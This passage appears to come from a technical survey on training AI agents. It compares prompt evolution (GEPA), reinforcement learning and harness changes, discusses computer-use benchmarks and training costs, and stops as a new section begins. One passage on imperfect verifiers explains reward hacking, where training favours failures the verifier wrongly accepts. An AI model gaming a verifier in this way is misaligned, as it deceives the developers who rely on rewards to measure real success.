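To fix this, the Tencent team passed the original tokens from turn to turn instead of rebuilding them from text. It also made training use the same parts of the network as the original run. Together, these changes reduced the gap between the log-probabilities in training and in use from 0.021 to 0.013. The smaller gap means training is more consistent, but it doesn't show that the agent copes better with an unfamiliar harness.

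OpenEnv is designed to reduce the work of connecting each environment to each training program and harness. Its maintainers describe it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). Every environment runs as a server with the same three commands: `reset` starts an attempt, `step` carries out an action and returns the observation and reward, and `state` returns the attempt's current status. Some environments also offer their tools through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, so an outside agent can use the same tools the model trained with.

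Automated rewards can penalize a model for failures in the scoring program. The OpenEnv maintainers describe one project, which trained a model to paint with code, where the scoring program returned a reward of zero when it failed, as if the painting had been bad. The developer changed the program to exclude those attempts. The maintainers' broader argument for OpenEnv is that a common interface saves developers work, but so far only they have reported this benefit. It is also unclear whether agents trained through a common interface transfer better.

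FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* proposes training open models with RL inside real harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. A natural test would be to train one model in a single harness and another in several, with the same number of rollouts, and then compare them in a harness that neither was trained in. Outside software repair, RIVER's gains on terminal tasks held across harnesses, which is one encouraging sign.

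## Prompt evolution against reinforcement learning on the same tasks

In most of the examples so far, people wrote the prompts and only the weights improved automatically. A program can also improve prompts automatically, using the same rollouts and scores as RL. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., July 2025) reported that such a program beat RL on five of six tasks with far fewer rollouts. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., May 2026) found that optimizing prompts alone usually levels off well below the performance RL reaches. Lakshya Agrawal is a lead author of both papers.

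### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on any system that calls a language model one or more times, with a prompt for each call. Reflexion's notes helped only with the task that had produced them, whereas GEPA looks for instructions that will help with new tasks. It keeps a pool of versions of the system, which at first contains only the original, and repeats these steps:

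1. It picks a parent version from the pool and runs it on three training tasks. It records what the model wrote, what the tools returned and any messages from the scoring program, such as compiler errors.
2. It selects one of the system's prompts, taking them in turn, and shows it to a language model along with the records and scores. This model works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. It runs the new version on the same three tasks and discards it if the score has not improved.
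4. If the score has improved, it tests the new version on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

A program that always revises the best version of a prompt tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead considers every version that has the top score on at least one validation example, drops those that another version matches or beats on every example, and picks one of the rest at random, with higher odds for versions that lead on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average score can therefore still pass on what it does well. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the best version.

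One of the systems answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. The original prompt for the second search was a single line that told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's replacement is about a page long. It explains that the first search used the question itself, so the second has to find what the first one missed, and it warns against rewording the question. In one of its examples, the first results cover the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region, such as the Madeira archipelago. Much of the new prompt describes the system around the model, which the original line did not do.

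### What a written critique adds to a score

RL reduces each rollout to a number. If that number only records success or failure, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, a rollout carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is 50%, and only 0.29 bits when $p$ is 5%. If every attempt fails, GRPO learns nothing.

A written critique of a failed attempt can still be specific. In the HotpotQA system, the feedback lists the documents the agent has yet to find. Identifying one article among a million takes about 20 bits, although only some of that information helps with the next question. The model that reads the critique can also identify which step went wrong, whereas GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage.

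Tiwari and colleagues tested RL with and without GEPA on a puzzle that their model almost never solved, finding a path between two points in a network. With RL alone, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 training steps. When they combined RL with GEPA, rewards appeared around step 50. The feedback showed where each proposed path failed, and GEPA used it to write prompts that let the model solve a few of the puzzles, which gave RL some successes to learn from.

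GEPA and GRPO do not learn from the same information. GEPA gets the names of the missing documents, while GRPO gets only a score that depends on them. GEPA's ability to use such feedback is an advantage, but better results from GEPA don't show that rewriting prompts works better than changing weights when both methods have the same feedback.

### GEPA and GRPO on Qwen3 8B

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 8B, and the table gives the test scores in percent. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task. HoVer requires finding all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model obeys exact rules about its output, such as using a certain word at least three times. In PUPA, the system must get help from an outside model while revealing as little private information as possible. AIME and LiveBench-Math are math tests.

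| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA leads by 6 points on average, but nearly all of this comes from the two search tasks. On the other four, its average lead is less than one point.

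The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That prompt scored 38.61%, against 35.88% for GRPO. However, GEPA kept searching until it had used 3,593 rollouts, and a user would not have known to stop at 678. Over whole runs, GEPA used about six times fewer rollouts than GRPO on average. Most of GEPA's rollouts went into validation, and it needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to find its best prompts.

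On IFBench, GRPO also scored below the untrained model. The test uses output rules that do not occur in the training data, so the GRPO-trained model may have overfit to the training rules.

AIME is the exception, with GRPO 6 points ahead. The test has 30 problems and each system attempted them five times, so the lead amounts to nine correct answers out of 150. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer an explanation for GEPA's difficulty there. A prompt optimizer has to recognise which prompts are better, and two prompts can get different scores either because one is better or by chance. Suppose the optimizer tries $N$ prompts on one question, with $M$ answers each, and prompt $n$ gives a correct answer with probability $p_n$. The expected variance of the measured scores is

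$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{M} + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

where the bar means an average over the $N$ prompts and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the variance of their true success rates $p_n$. The first term comes from chance and shrinks with more answers, while the second reflects real differences between prompts. Gao and colleagues estimated both terms with 16 prompts and 128 answers per question. On IFBench the real differences were larger, while on AIME chance was. An optimizer that tries each of 30 AIME questions twice can have a standard error of about 6 points, so it cannot reliably spot a prompt that is 2 points better. Adding questions does not solve this, because different questions favour different prompts and the averages move closer together.

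This is partly a weakness of the search rather than of prompts. When Gao and colleagues used only the two AIME questions on which prompts differed most, they found a prompt that also helped on other math tests. GEPA raised the AIME score of a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 49.3% to 59.3%. That model also gained 9 points on average from prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, so GEPA's prompts are not always specific to one model.

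### The strength of the GRPO baseline

Agrawal and colleagues trained the GRPO models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each of the 500 training steps used 4 tasks with 12 rollouts per task, for 24,000 rollouts in total. The team tried several settings by hand and used validation scores to stop early. The training sets were small, with 150 examples each for HotpotQA and HoVer, so a full run used each example about 13 times. According to the paper, gradients accumulate for 20 steps before each update. The description is ambiguous, but if these are training steps, the weights changed only 25 times in a full run.

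LoRA is probably not the reason for GRPO's weak results. The team repeated the comparison on a shorter version of HoVer with all the weights trainable, and GEPA's lead was similar.

The rollout budget is a more serious concern, since the paper notes that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. But 24,000 rollouts can be enough for some tasks, as Feng and colleagues needed only 19,200 to raise a small model from 4% to 86% on ALFWorld. GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA suggests that the small training set or the settings also held it back.

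The GEPA paper doesn't include a longer GRPO run, so the closest evidence is from Tiwari and colleagues, who used the same 8-billion-parameter model. In CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function returns. In HoVer-hard, it writes one follow-up search query to find the remaining articles it needs to check a claim. When the team compared the scores below, the RL run on CodeIO had used about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times the budget in the GEPA paper.

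| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| RL alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Here RL beats GEPA by 11 and 10 points. Starting RL with a prompt that GEPA had already improved made almost no difference to the final result, which suggests that RL eventually teaches the model whatever the prompt had supplied.

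### Fast-Slow Training: prompts and weights in turn

The last row of the table is the method that Tiwari and colleagues propose. They call the weights "slow" and the prompts "fast", because a prompt can change at once and costs little to replace. Fast-Slow Training looks for the weights $\theta$ and the set of prompts $\Phi$ that together maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta, \Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ \phi \sim U(\Phi),\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

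where $x$ is a task, $\phi$ a prompt drawn from $\Phi$ with equal chances, $y$ the model's response and $r$ its reward. Training runs in cycles. First, GEPA tests and rewrites prompts with the current model, starting from those of the previous cycle, and keeps the best four or eight. Next come six RL steps in which the prompts stay fixed. For each task, the rollouts are divided equally among the prompts, and RL compares all of them as one group, so the model also learns from the differences between prompts. Then GEPA starts again with the updated model.

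To estimate where each method would end up, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the validation scores,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the amount of training, $R_0$ the starting score and $A$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. ($C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set where and how steeply it rises.) Fast-Slow Training had the higher ceiling on all three main tasks: 47.4% against 43.0% for RL on CodeIO, 49.2% against 46.4% on math, and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

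The last of these gaps is probably overestimated. RL's best measured score on HoVer-hard, 19.7%, is higher than its fitted ceiling, and Fast-Slow Training leads by about 3 points in measured scores instead of 8. In shorter runs with longer cycles, the fitted gap was 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Fast-Slow Training matched RL's best score in a third of the training steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 71% of the steps on math. But GEPA also needs rollouts, and when those are included, the saving falls to 51% on the first two tasks and 16% on math. Each step also took about twice as long as an RL step on CodeIO.

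*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) similarly evolves prompts alongside RL. In its experiments on math problems, the combination also beat either method alone.

### Drift and the ability to learn a second task

Training for one task can damage a model's other abilities. A common measure of how far a model has moved is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model,

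$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{train}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

which is zero if both assign the same probabilities to every text and grows as the trained model produces more text that the base model would find unlikely. At equal reward, Fast-Slow Training had up to 70% less KL divergence than RL. Since the prompts carry some of what the model needs for the task, the weights don't have to change as much. Math was an exception, with no difference between the methods. Tiwari and colleagues had started from a different model there, one that followed instructions less well, and they think it made little use of the prompts.

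A model can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In one experiment, a model trained on math with RL and another trained on math with Fast-Slow Training were then given the same ordinary RL training on HoVer-hard. The RL model's score dropped to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. The Fast-Slow model learned almost as well as a model with no earlier math training.

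Groups in which every attempt fails provide no training signal, which may be why the RL model never recovered, but this doesn't explain the initial drop. RL also doesn't always destroy the ability to learn a second task. The effect was much milder when the first task was physics, and the RL model still reached 19.9% on HoVer-hard, compared with 24.2% for the Fast-Slow model.

In a third test, a single run switched from HoVer to CodeIO after 200 steps and to physics after another 200. During the CodeIO stage, RL gained 2.6 points and Fast-Slow Training gained 21.3.

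The drawback of the smaller change in the weights is that the model comes to depend on its prompts. On CodeIO, the Fast-Slow model scored 43.1% with its evolved prompt but only 25.1% with the original one, while the RL model scored 38.1% without an evolved prompt. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) similarly reports that when dialogue agents have the rules in context during RL, the knowledge stays in the harness.

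### How both papers can be right

The papers measure different stages of learning. A good prompt brings most of its benefit within a few hundred or a few thousand rollouts, while RL improves more slowly but can continue for much longer. GEPA can therefore lead RL with 24,000 rollouts and 150 examples but fall behind with ten times the budget.

The starting prompts also differed. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues began with a line that included almost nothing about the purpose of the second search. The starting prompt for HoVer-hard already included an instruction to write a follow-up query for the articles still missing, which is much of what GEPA had to discover on HotpotQA. Some of GEPA's 20-point gain there may therefore come from information that a careful developer would have included from the start.

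Finally, a prompt can supply a missing fact or rule more easily than a missing skill. The evolved prompt for CodeIO is largely a list of warnings, such as not to invent a number when a calculation gets long, but the model still has to do the calculation. The math results also fit this pattern. When Tiwari and colleagues separated the contributions of weights and prompts, almost all of the improvement on math came from the weights, while both mattered on the other tasks.

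*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with smaller models. It compared automatic changes to the harness, including its code, with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. On search questions, changing the harness needed far fewer rollouts to match fine-tuning's best result. On math, it barely helped until the model had been fine-tuned a little.

### Longer agent tasks

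Most of these tasks are short. CodeIO and the math tests require one answer, HoVer-hard requires one query, and the longest systems in the GEPA paper make about three searches. Several 2026 studies cover longer tasks, though none exactly repeats the comparison of GEPA with GRPO.

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) applies GEPA to agents that act over many turns. The agents used GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning turned off, and Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the prompts. Two of the tests simulate customer service, one for a shop and one for a phone company. The paper also tries a simpler method, in which a coding agent reads a fixed set of recorded rollouts once, analyses them with its own programs and writes a prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

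| Test | Original prompt | GEPA | One pass by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 74.0 | 83.3 |
| Customer service, shop | 32.5 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Customer service, phone company | 19.2 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |

GEPA failed on the phone company tasks because it overlooked an action the agents never took. In one task, a customer had no service for two separate reasons, one of them a billing problem, but no agent in the 50 recorded rollouts had used the payment tool. An optimizer that reads a few rollouts at a time can easily miss such an omission. The coding agent counted tool calls across all the rollouts, and its prompt included the missing rule.

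The study did not train any agents with RL. For a rough comparison, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 95.0% on ALFWorld for an RL-trained model with only 1.5 billion parameters, 12 points above the first study's best prompt.

With very few rollouts, prompt evolution may do nothing. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA's optimizer 64 rollouts with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the model's ALFWorld score stayed at 64.2%. When the optimizer worked only on rules for controlling the agent's behaviour, the score rose to 76.1% with 32 rollouts, and to 72.4% in another run with 64. The useful rules were simple, such as not repeating an action that had no effect and opening a closed container before taking something from it. On WebShop, the optimizer found no rule worth adding.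 RL had raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate there from 8% to 75%, but with 300 times as many rollouts.

In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest match to the original comparison on long tasks, using software repair. They started from one model and a simple harness, then either let Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the harness or trained the model with GRPO. On 110 new tasks, the rewritten harness solved 21.2% and the trained model 20.3%, a difference of one task. Doing both solved 27.6%. The target for RL was about 7,200 rollouts, even fewer than in the GEPA paper, while the harness search had help from a much stronger model. The result shows that the two kinds of improvement add to each other on long tasks, but it is weak evidence about which would do better with a large budget.

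In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at which errors each method removes. Their agents plan multi-day trips, using tools to look up flights, hotels and distances. The team trained the weights with SFT on the model's own best rollouts instead of with RL. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on 72 new tasks.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
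| Original harness and weights | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Improved harness | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Trained weights | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The smaller model often got stuck in loops or ran out of steps before delivering a plan. Improving the harness raised the share of tasks with a delivered plan from 55% to 90%, but it did not reduce the number of plans that were complete but poor. Training the larger model's weights cut such plans from about 25% of rollouts to about 5%. The training rollouts came from the improved harness, so the trained models had already learned from it, which was enough to make it unnecessary for the larger model.

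## Which tasks suit prompting and which suit training

Most teams that deploy agents do not train them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot trials. Fourteen teams prompted existing models without changing the weights, five used SFT, and one, in scientific discovery, used models trained with RL.

### How companies build the agents they deploy

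The study ran from April to November 2025. Alongside the interviews, Pan and colleagues ran an online survey of people who build agents, which drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. The 70% figure comes from the interviews alone. The interview sample is not random, because the researchers began with teams they knew at large technology companies and then recruited more widely. Even a random sample of 20 would be consistent with a true share from about 46% to 88%. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

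Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Others said that SFT and RL take a lot of work and that they would have to retrain whenever the underlying model changed. Prompts have a milder form of the same problem. One team runs old models next to new ones because its prompts and harness depend on how the old ones behave.

Most of the deployed agents are simple. In the survey, 79% of respondents wrote their prompts by hand, often with some help from a language model, while 9% used a prompt optimizer. About half the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

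HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Advanced fine-tuning techniques for multi-agent orchestration*, a repost of an article by Amazon's cloud business AWS, says one in four high-stakes applications need fine-tuning or similar training. That is close to the six in 20 teams from the interviews, but AWS sells such training and was describing its work with Amazon and large corporate customers.

Most of the teams that "only prompt" use a model that another company has already trained as an agent. Seventeen of the 20 used closed commercial models, and ten named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had trained with RL to use tools. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM in 2022, the prompt had to supply the whole pattern of thinking and acting, but a company that prompts a 2025 model only has to add its own rules and tools. The interviews are therefore better evidence of who does the training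 than of whether agents need it. Model companies have since done more training for office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a 2026 model, describes "targeted training for professional environments".

### Company workflows

One team in the study by Pan and colleagues runs an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The developers fixed the order of the steps, but the model works freely within each one. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows like this.

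Prompting suits such work because the rules are written as text and they change. Suppose an insurer stops requiring approval for a certain scan. A developer can edit one line of the prompt, or replace the policy document the agent looks up, and the agent has the new rule for the next case. The legal department can also read the new rule. If the agent had learned the old rule through training, the developer would have to collect new cases and retrain it, and nobody could inspect the weights to confirm that the old rule was gone.

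RL would also have little feedback to learn from. The insurance team finds out about mistakes late, through financial losses or delayed approvals. In the survey, 74% of respondents who described their evaluation relied on people to check the agent's output. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and without one a team can hardly measure whether training helped.

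One team had most of what training requires. Its agent maintains computer infrastructure and handles so many tasks that a commercial model would cost too much. The agent explores freely in a sandbox, where automatic tests check its changes before they reach the live system. The team fine-tuned an open model on processors the company already owned.

Speed can also be a reason to train, since a small tuned model usually responds faster than a large general one. Three of the four teams with a strict limit on response time tuned their models' weights.

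### Computer use from screenshots

A computer-use agent receives the screen as an image and controls the mouse and keyboard. Developers can use a prompt to tell it which menu to open, but they can't easily use one to teach it to click a small button accurately.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop with a browser, office programs, an email client and an image editor. The agent writes commands such as `click(300, 540)`, which clicks the point at those coordinates. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can reset to a saved state. After each attempt, a script checks the result. For example, if the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script looks for them in the browser's files.

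With screenshots alone, the best prompted model, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, completed 5.8% of the tasks. Students who had not used the software before completed 72.4%. The models misjudged coordinates, repeated actions and could not handle unexpected windows. With worked examples in the prompt, which had been effective for ReAct, the success rate in an early trial was only 2.8%, though Xie and colleagues blamed this partly on the missing history of earlier steps.

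Changing the harness helped more. GPT-4V's score rose from 5.3% to 12.2% when the harness also supplied the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen and their positions. But some programs support the accessibility tree poorly, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

In January 2025 OpenAI released a model trained to use computers, which *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through RL. It completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks, against 22.0% for the previous best system. GPT-4o had completed 5.0% when Xie and colleagues prompted it with screenshots. Training may not explain all of the gap between the two models, because Xie and colleagues stopped every attempt after 15 steps, and OpenAI found that its agent did better when allowed more steps.

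The prompt still mattered after training. When OpenAI asked the agent to find a concert hall on a booking site, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. When the prompt also gave exact hours and a hint to check the site's filters, it succeeded in 8 of 10. On a text-editing task in an unusual web editor, it succeeded in 4 of 10. OpenAI noted that the agent struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training.

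### From browser practice to desktops and phones

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 reached 47.5% on OSWorld in September 2025. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the company trained it in repeated rounds of further pretraining, SFT and RL, using several thousand virtual machines. Most of the RL tasks for operating screens took place in a web browser, including research questions to answer from screenshots and errands on 690 ordinary websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after RL in the last round.

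| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 64.6 | 73.3 |

ByteDance describes the OSWorld improvement as "nearly 10.5%", a relative figure equivalent to 4.5 points, or about 17 tasks. On AndroidWorld, the gain is 8.7 points, or about 10 of 116 tasks. The model thus gained at least as much on desktops and phones as on websites, where it had trained most.

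This is evidence of transfer, but the model's earlier training stages had included recorded attempts at computer and phone tasks, so RL could improve skills the model already had. ByteDance also trained several copies of the model separately, on browsing, games and terminal tools among other things, and merged them by averaging their weights. The gains may therefore not come entirely from browser practice.

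The harness made a larger difference on one test, BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions. UI-TARS-2, which was trained to click through screens, scored 7.0% when it could use only the screen and 29.6% when it could also use a terminal and other tools.

### Where OSWorld stands now

Developers now report scores on OSWorld-Verified, which XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5, a general model working without the accessibility tree, at 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2%. Both scores are above the students' 72.4%, although the students took the original version and were using unfamiliar software.

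Those tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, respond to a message that arrives midway and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, earned 54.8% of the available points on OSWorld 2.0 but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

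Agents forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. These problems had replaced clicking as the main difficulty. They arise in office work generally, and a person doing the same job through text commands would face them too.

Scores rose within months. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 as earning 77.9% of the points and fully completing 41.7% of tasks, although Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the points on the tasks that work without internet access. The share of tasks fully completed is the better guide to what a company could delegate, because a half-filed expense claim is of little use.

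### The conditions that favour training

Computer use had what the insurance workflow lacked, starting with a score that a program can compute. The score doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the verifier passes a share $\alpha$ of successful attempts and a share $\beta$ of failed ones. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

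If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, an agent can earn more reward only by succeeding more often, and the verifier's mistakes only weaken the signal. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, an increase in $p$ raises the reward 60% as much as it would with a perfect verifier. But training can also raise $\beta$ by favouring the kinds of failure that the verifier accepts, which is called reward hacking.

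UI-TARS-2 trained with an imperfect verifier of this sort. For errands on websites, which have no reference answer, ByteDance had the model itself judge each attempt from its text and last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, the judge reached an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of its "success" verdicts that are right with the share of true successes it identifies. It marked a fairly large number of failed attempts as successes. Training still worked, and ByteDance found no substantial reward hacking when it inspected the rewards by hand. The company's explanation is that even a failed attempt contains many correct steps, which the mistaken reward reinforces.

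Training also needs a place where mistakes do no harm. An agent that learned in a real mailbox or bank account would send thousands of wrong messages or payments. Building copies of such systems takes work. *OSWorld 2.0* needed its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, for its 108 tasks.

The agent must also succeed sometimes before RL begins. Prompted models reached a 5% success rate on OSWorld in 2024. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. This helps explain why ByteDance did so much pretraining and SFT before RL.

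Teams that use closed models can train them only if the provider offers training as a service. The rules should also stay the same long enough for the investment in training to pay off, and the agent should handle enough tasks to spread the cost.

### Amazon's 72 training tasks

When most of these conditions hold, a small number of tasks can be enough. Amazon Science's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes how AWS scientists trained Qwen2.5-32B in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps in which the agent calls the apps' functions through code. In one task, the agent had to add dates to file names and move files from other years to the recycle bin. It found no function for renaming files, so it used the one for moving them, and the whole task took 32 calls.

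RL on 72 training tasks raised the model's success rate from 39.2% to 72%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.0 scored about 69%. The trained agent also learned to read a function's documentation before writing code that used it.

RL tries each of the 72 tasks many times, so the number of attempts is much larger than 72. The model's starting success rate of 39% also helped, because a model that succeeds that often should rarely fail every attempt in a group. Amazon Science reports that in some experiments training had an effect from the first step.

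The scientists used existing environments and automatic checks, and chose tasks that didn't need a simulated customer. A company with its own internal software would have to build these environments and checks first, which could easily cost more than the training. Amazon Science puts the cost at 1% to 2% of what comparable performance from proprietary models costs, but doesn't specify which costs it is comparing.

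Model size also mattered. RL raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters only from 4% to 10% on questions that require several searches. The researchers concluded that RL alone could not make up for weak reasoning in small models, and suggested training them on a stronger model's output instead.

In June 2026 AWS began selling this kind of training. *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) describes a hosted service that trains a model in the customer's own agent environment. AWS says the service saves weeks of work on training infrastructure and that a small specialised model can match a larger general one on the customer's tasks. The customer still has to define what counts as a good result.

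### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs $20,000 and lets a developer remove 6,000 tokens of instructions from the prompt. The harness sends the prompt again at every turn, so a task with ten turns saves 60,000 input tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that is $0.06 per task. If $F$ is the cost of training and $s$ the saving per task, training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{s} = \frac{20{,}000}{0.06} \approx 333{,}000$$

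tasks. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which is called caching. If caching cuts the price of the repeated instructions tenfold, the saving falls to $0.006 and the break-even point rises to about 3.3 million tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, that would take nine years instead of eleven months.

Shortening the prompt is a poor reason to train most deployed agents. Pan and colleagues found that about half of these agents had prompts under 500 tokens. Removing such a prompt would save at most half a cent over ten turns, even without caching, so training would pay off only after at least 4 million tasks.

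Other savings can be much larger. The next table keeps the training cost at $20,000 and adds two cases. In the first, training also prevents 5 failures per 100 tasks, and each failure would cost $2 of an employee's time. In the second, each task uses 200,000 input tokens, and a trained small model at $1 per million input tokens replaces a general model at $10, the list price of GPT-6 Astra.

| What training saves | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
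|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt, no caching | $0.06 | 333,000 |
| Longer prompt, cached | $0.006 | 3.3 million |
| Longer prompt, cached, and fewer failures | $0.106 | 189,000 |
| Switch to a cheaper model | $1.80 | 11,000 |

The last row assumes the small model does the job equally well. The AppWorld result suggests this is possible, at least where a good simulator exists.

The sum leaves out several costs. AWS charges for the text the model reads and writes during training and for the updates to its weights, but engineers also have to build the environment and the verifier. A trained model may also need its own hardware, and one processor rented at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, nearly as much as the training. Improving the prompt costs money too, since GEPA used a few thousand rollouts per task.

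Retraining may be the largest cost missing from this calculation. If a better base model appears every six months and the company retrains each time, it has only six months to recover each $20,000. In the first row of the table, that requires about 1,800 tasks a day. A prompted agent can often switch to the new model after some testing and editing.

The case for training is stronger for long computer tasks because each one is expensive to run. Steel.dev lists one agent on OSWorld 2.0 at $15.70 per task. Training that made such an agent 10% cheaper to run would save $1.57 per task and recover its cost after about 12,700 tasks. A saving of that size is plausible, since UI-TARS-2 needed fewer steps for website tasks as its training went on.

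## Training in one text world and testing in another

Training an agent is easier to justify if the agent also improves in environments it wasn't trained in, because one round of training could then serve many jobs. Two controlled studies from early 2026 measured this by training agents in one small text environment and testing them in others. In one study, about 7 to 8% of the improvement carried over. In the other study, agents usually got worse in the environments they hadn't trained in.

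### Three meanings of generalisation

An agent that has learned to find mugs in one set of kitchens may also find them in kitchens it has never seen. This is generalisation to new tasks in the same environment, where commands, messages and scoring stay the same. The GiGPO agents' results in ALFWorld and WebShop were of this type. Generalisation to a new environment is harder. For example, an agent trained on household chores in ALFWorld would have to shop in WebShop, with unfamiliar commands and pages. An agent may also generalise to a different kind of work, as when Wei and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs and its math scores improved.

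Papers often claim generalisation without specifying which kind they mean. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found papers making this claim about agents that move objects around various indoor rooms, agents that also do so outdoors, and agents that work on several sorts of website. They use the term only for agents that keep performing well on cases missing from their training data. For example, an agent fine-tuned on Delta's booking site should also be able to use Frontier's.

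The survey also distinguishes general methods from general agents. ReAct is a general method because it works in both a household game and a shop if developers supply suitable data for each. An agent fine-tuned with ReAct in the game may still fail in the shop.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain more broadly. It counts a move from Amazon to eBay as staying in the same domain, since the tasks are similar, and a move from shopping to math as crossing domains. According to the paper, much of the evidence that RL generalises comes from tests within a domain.

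### Five environments, one at a time

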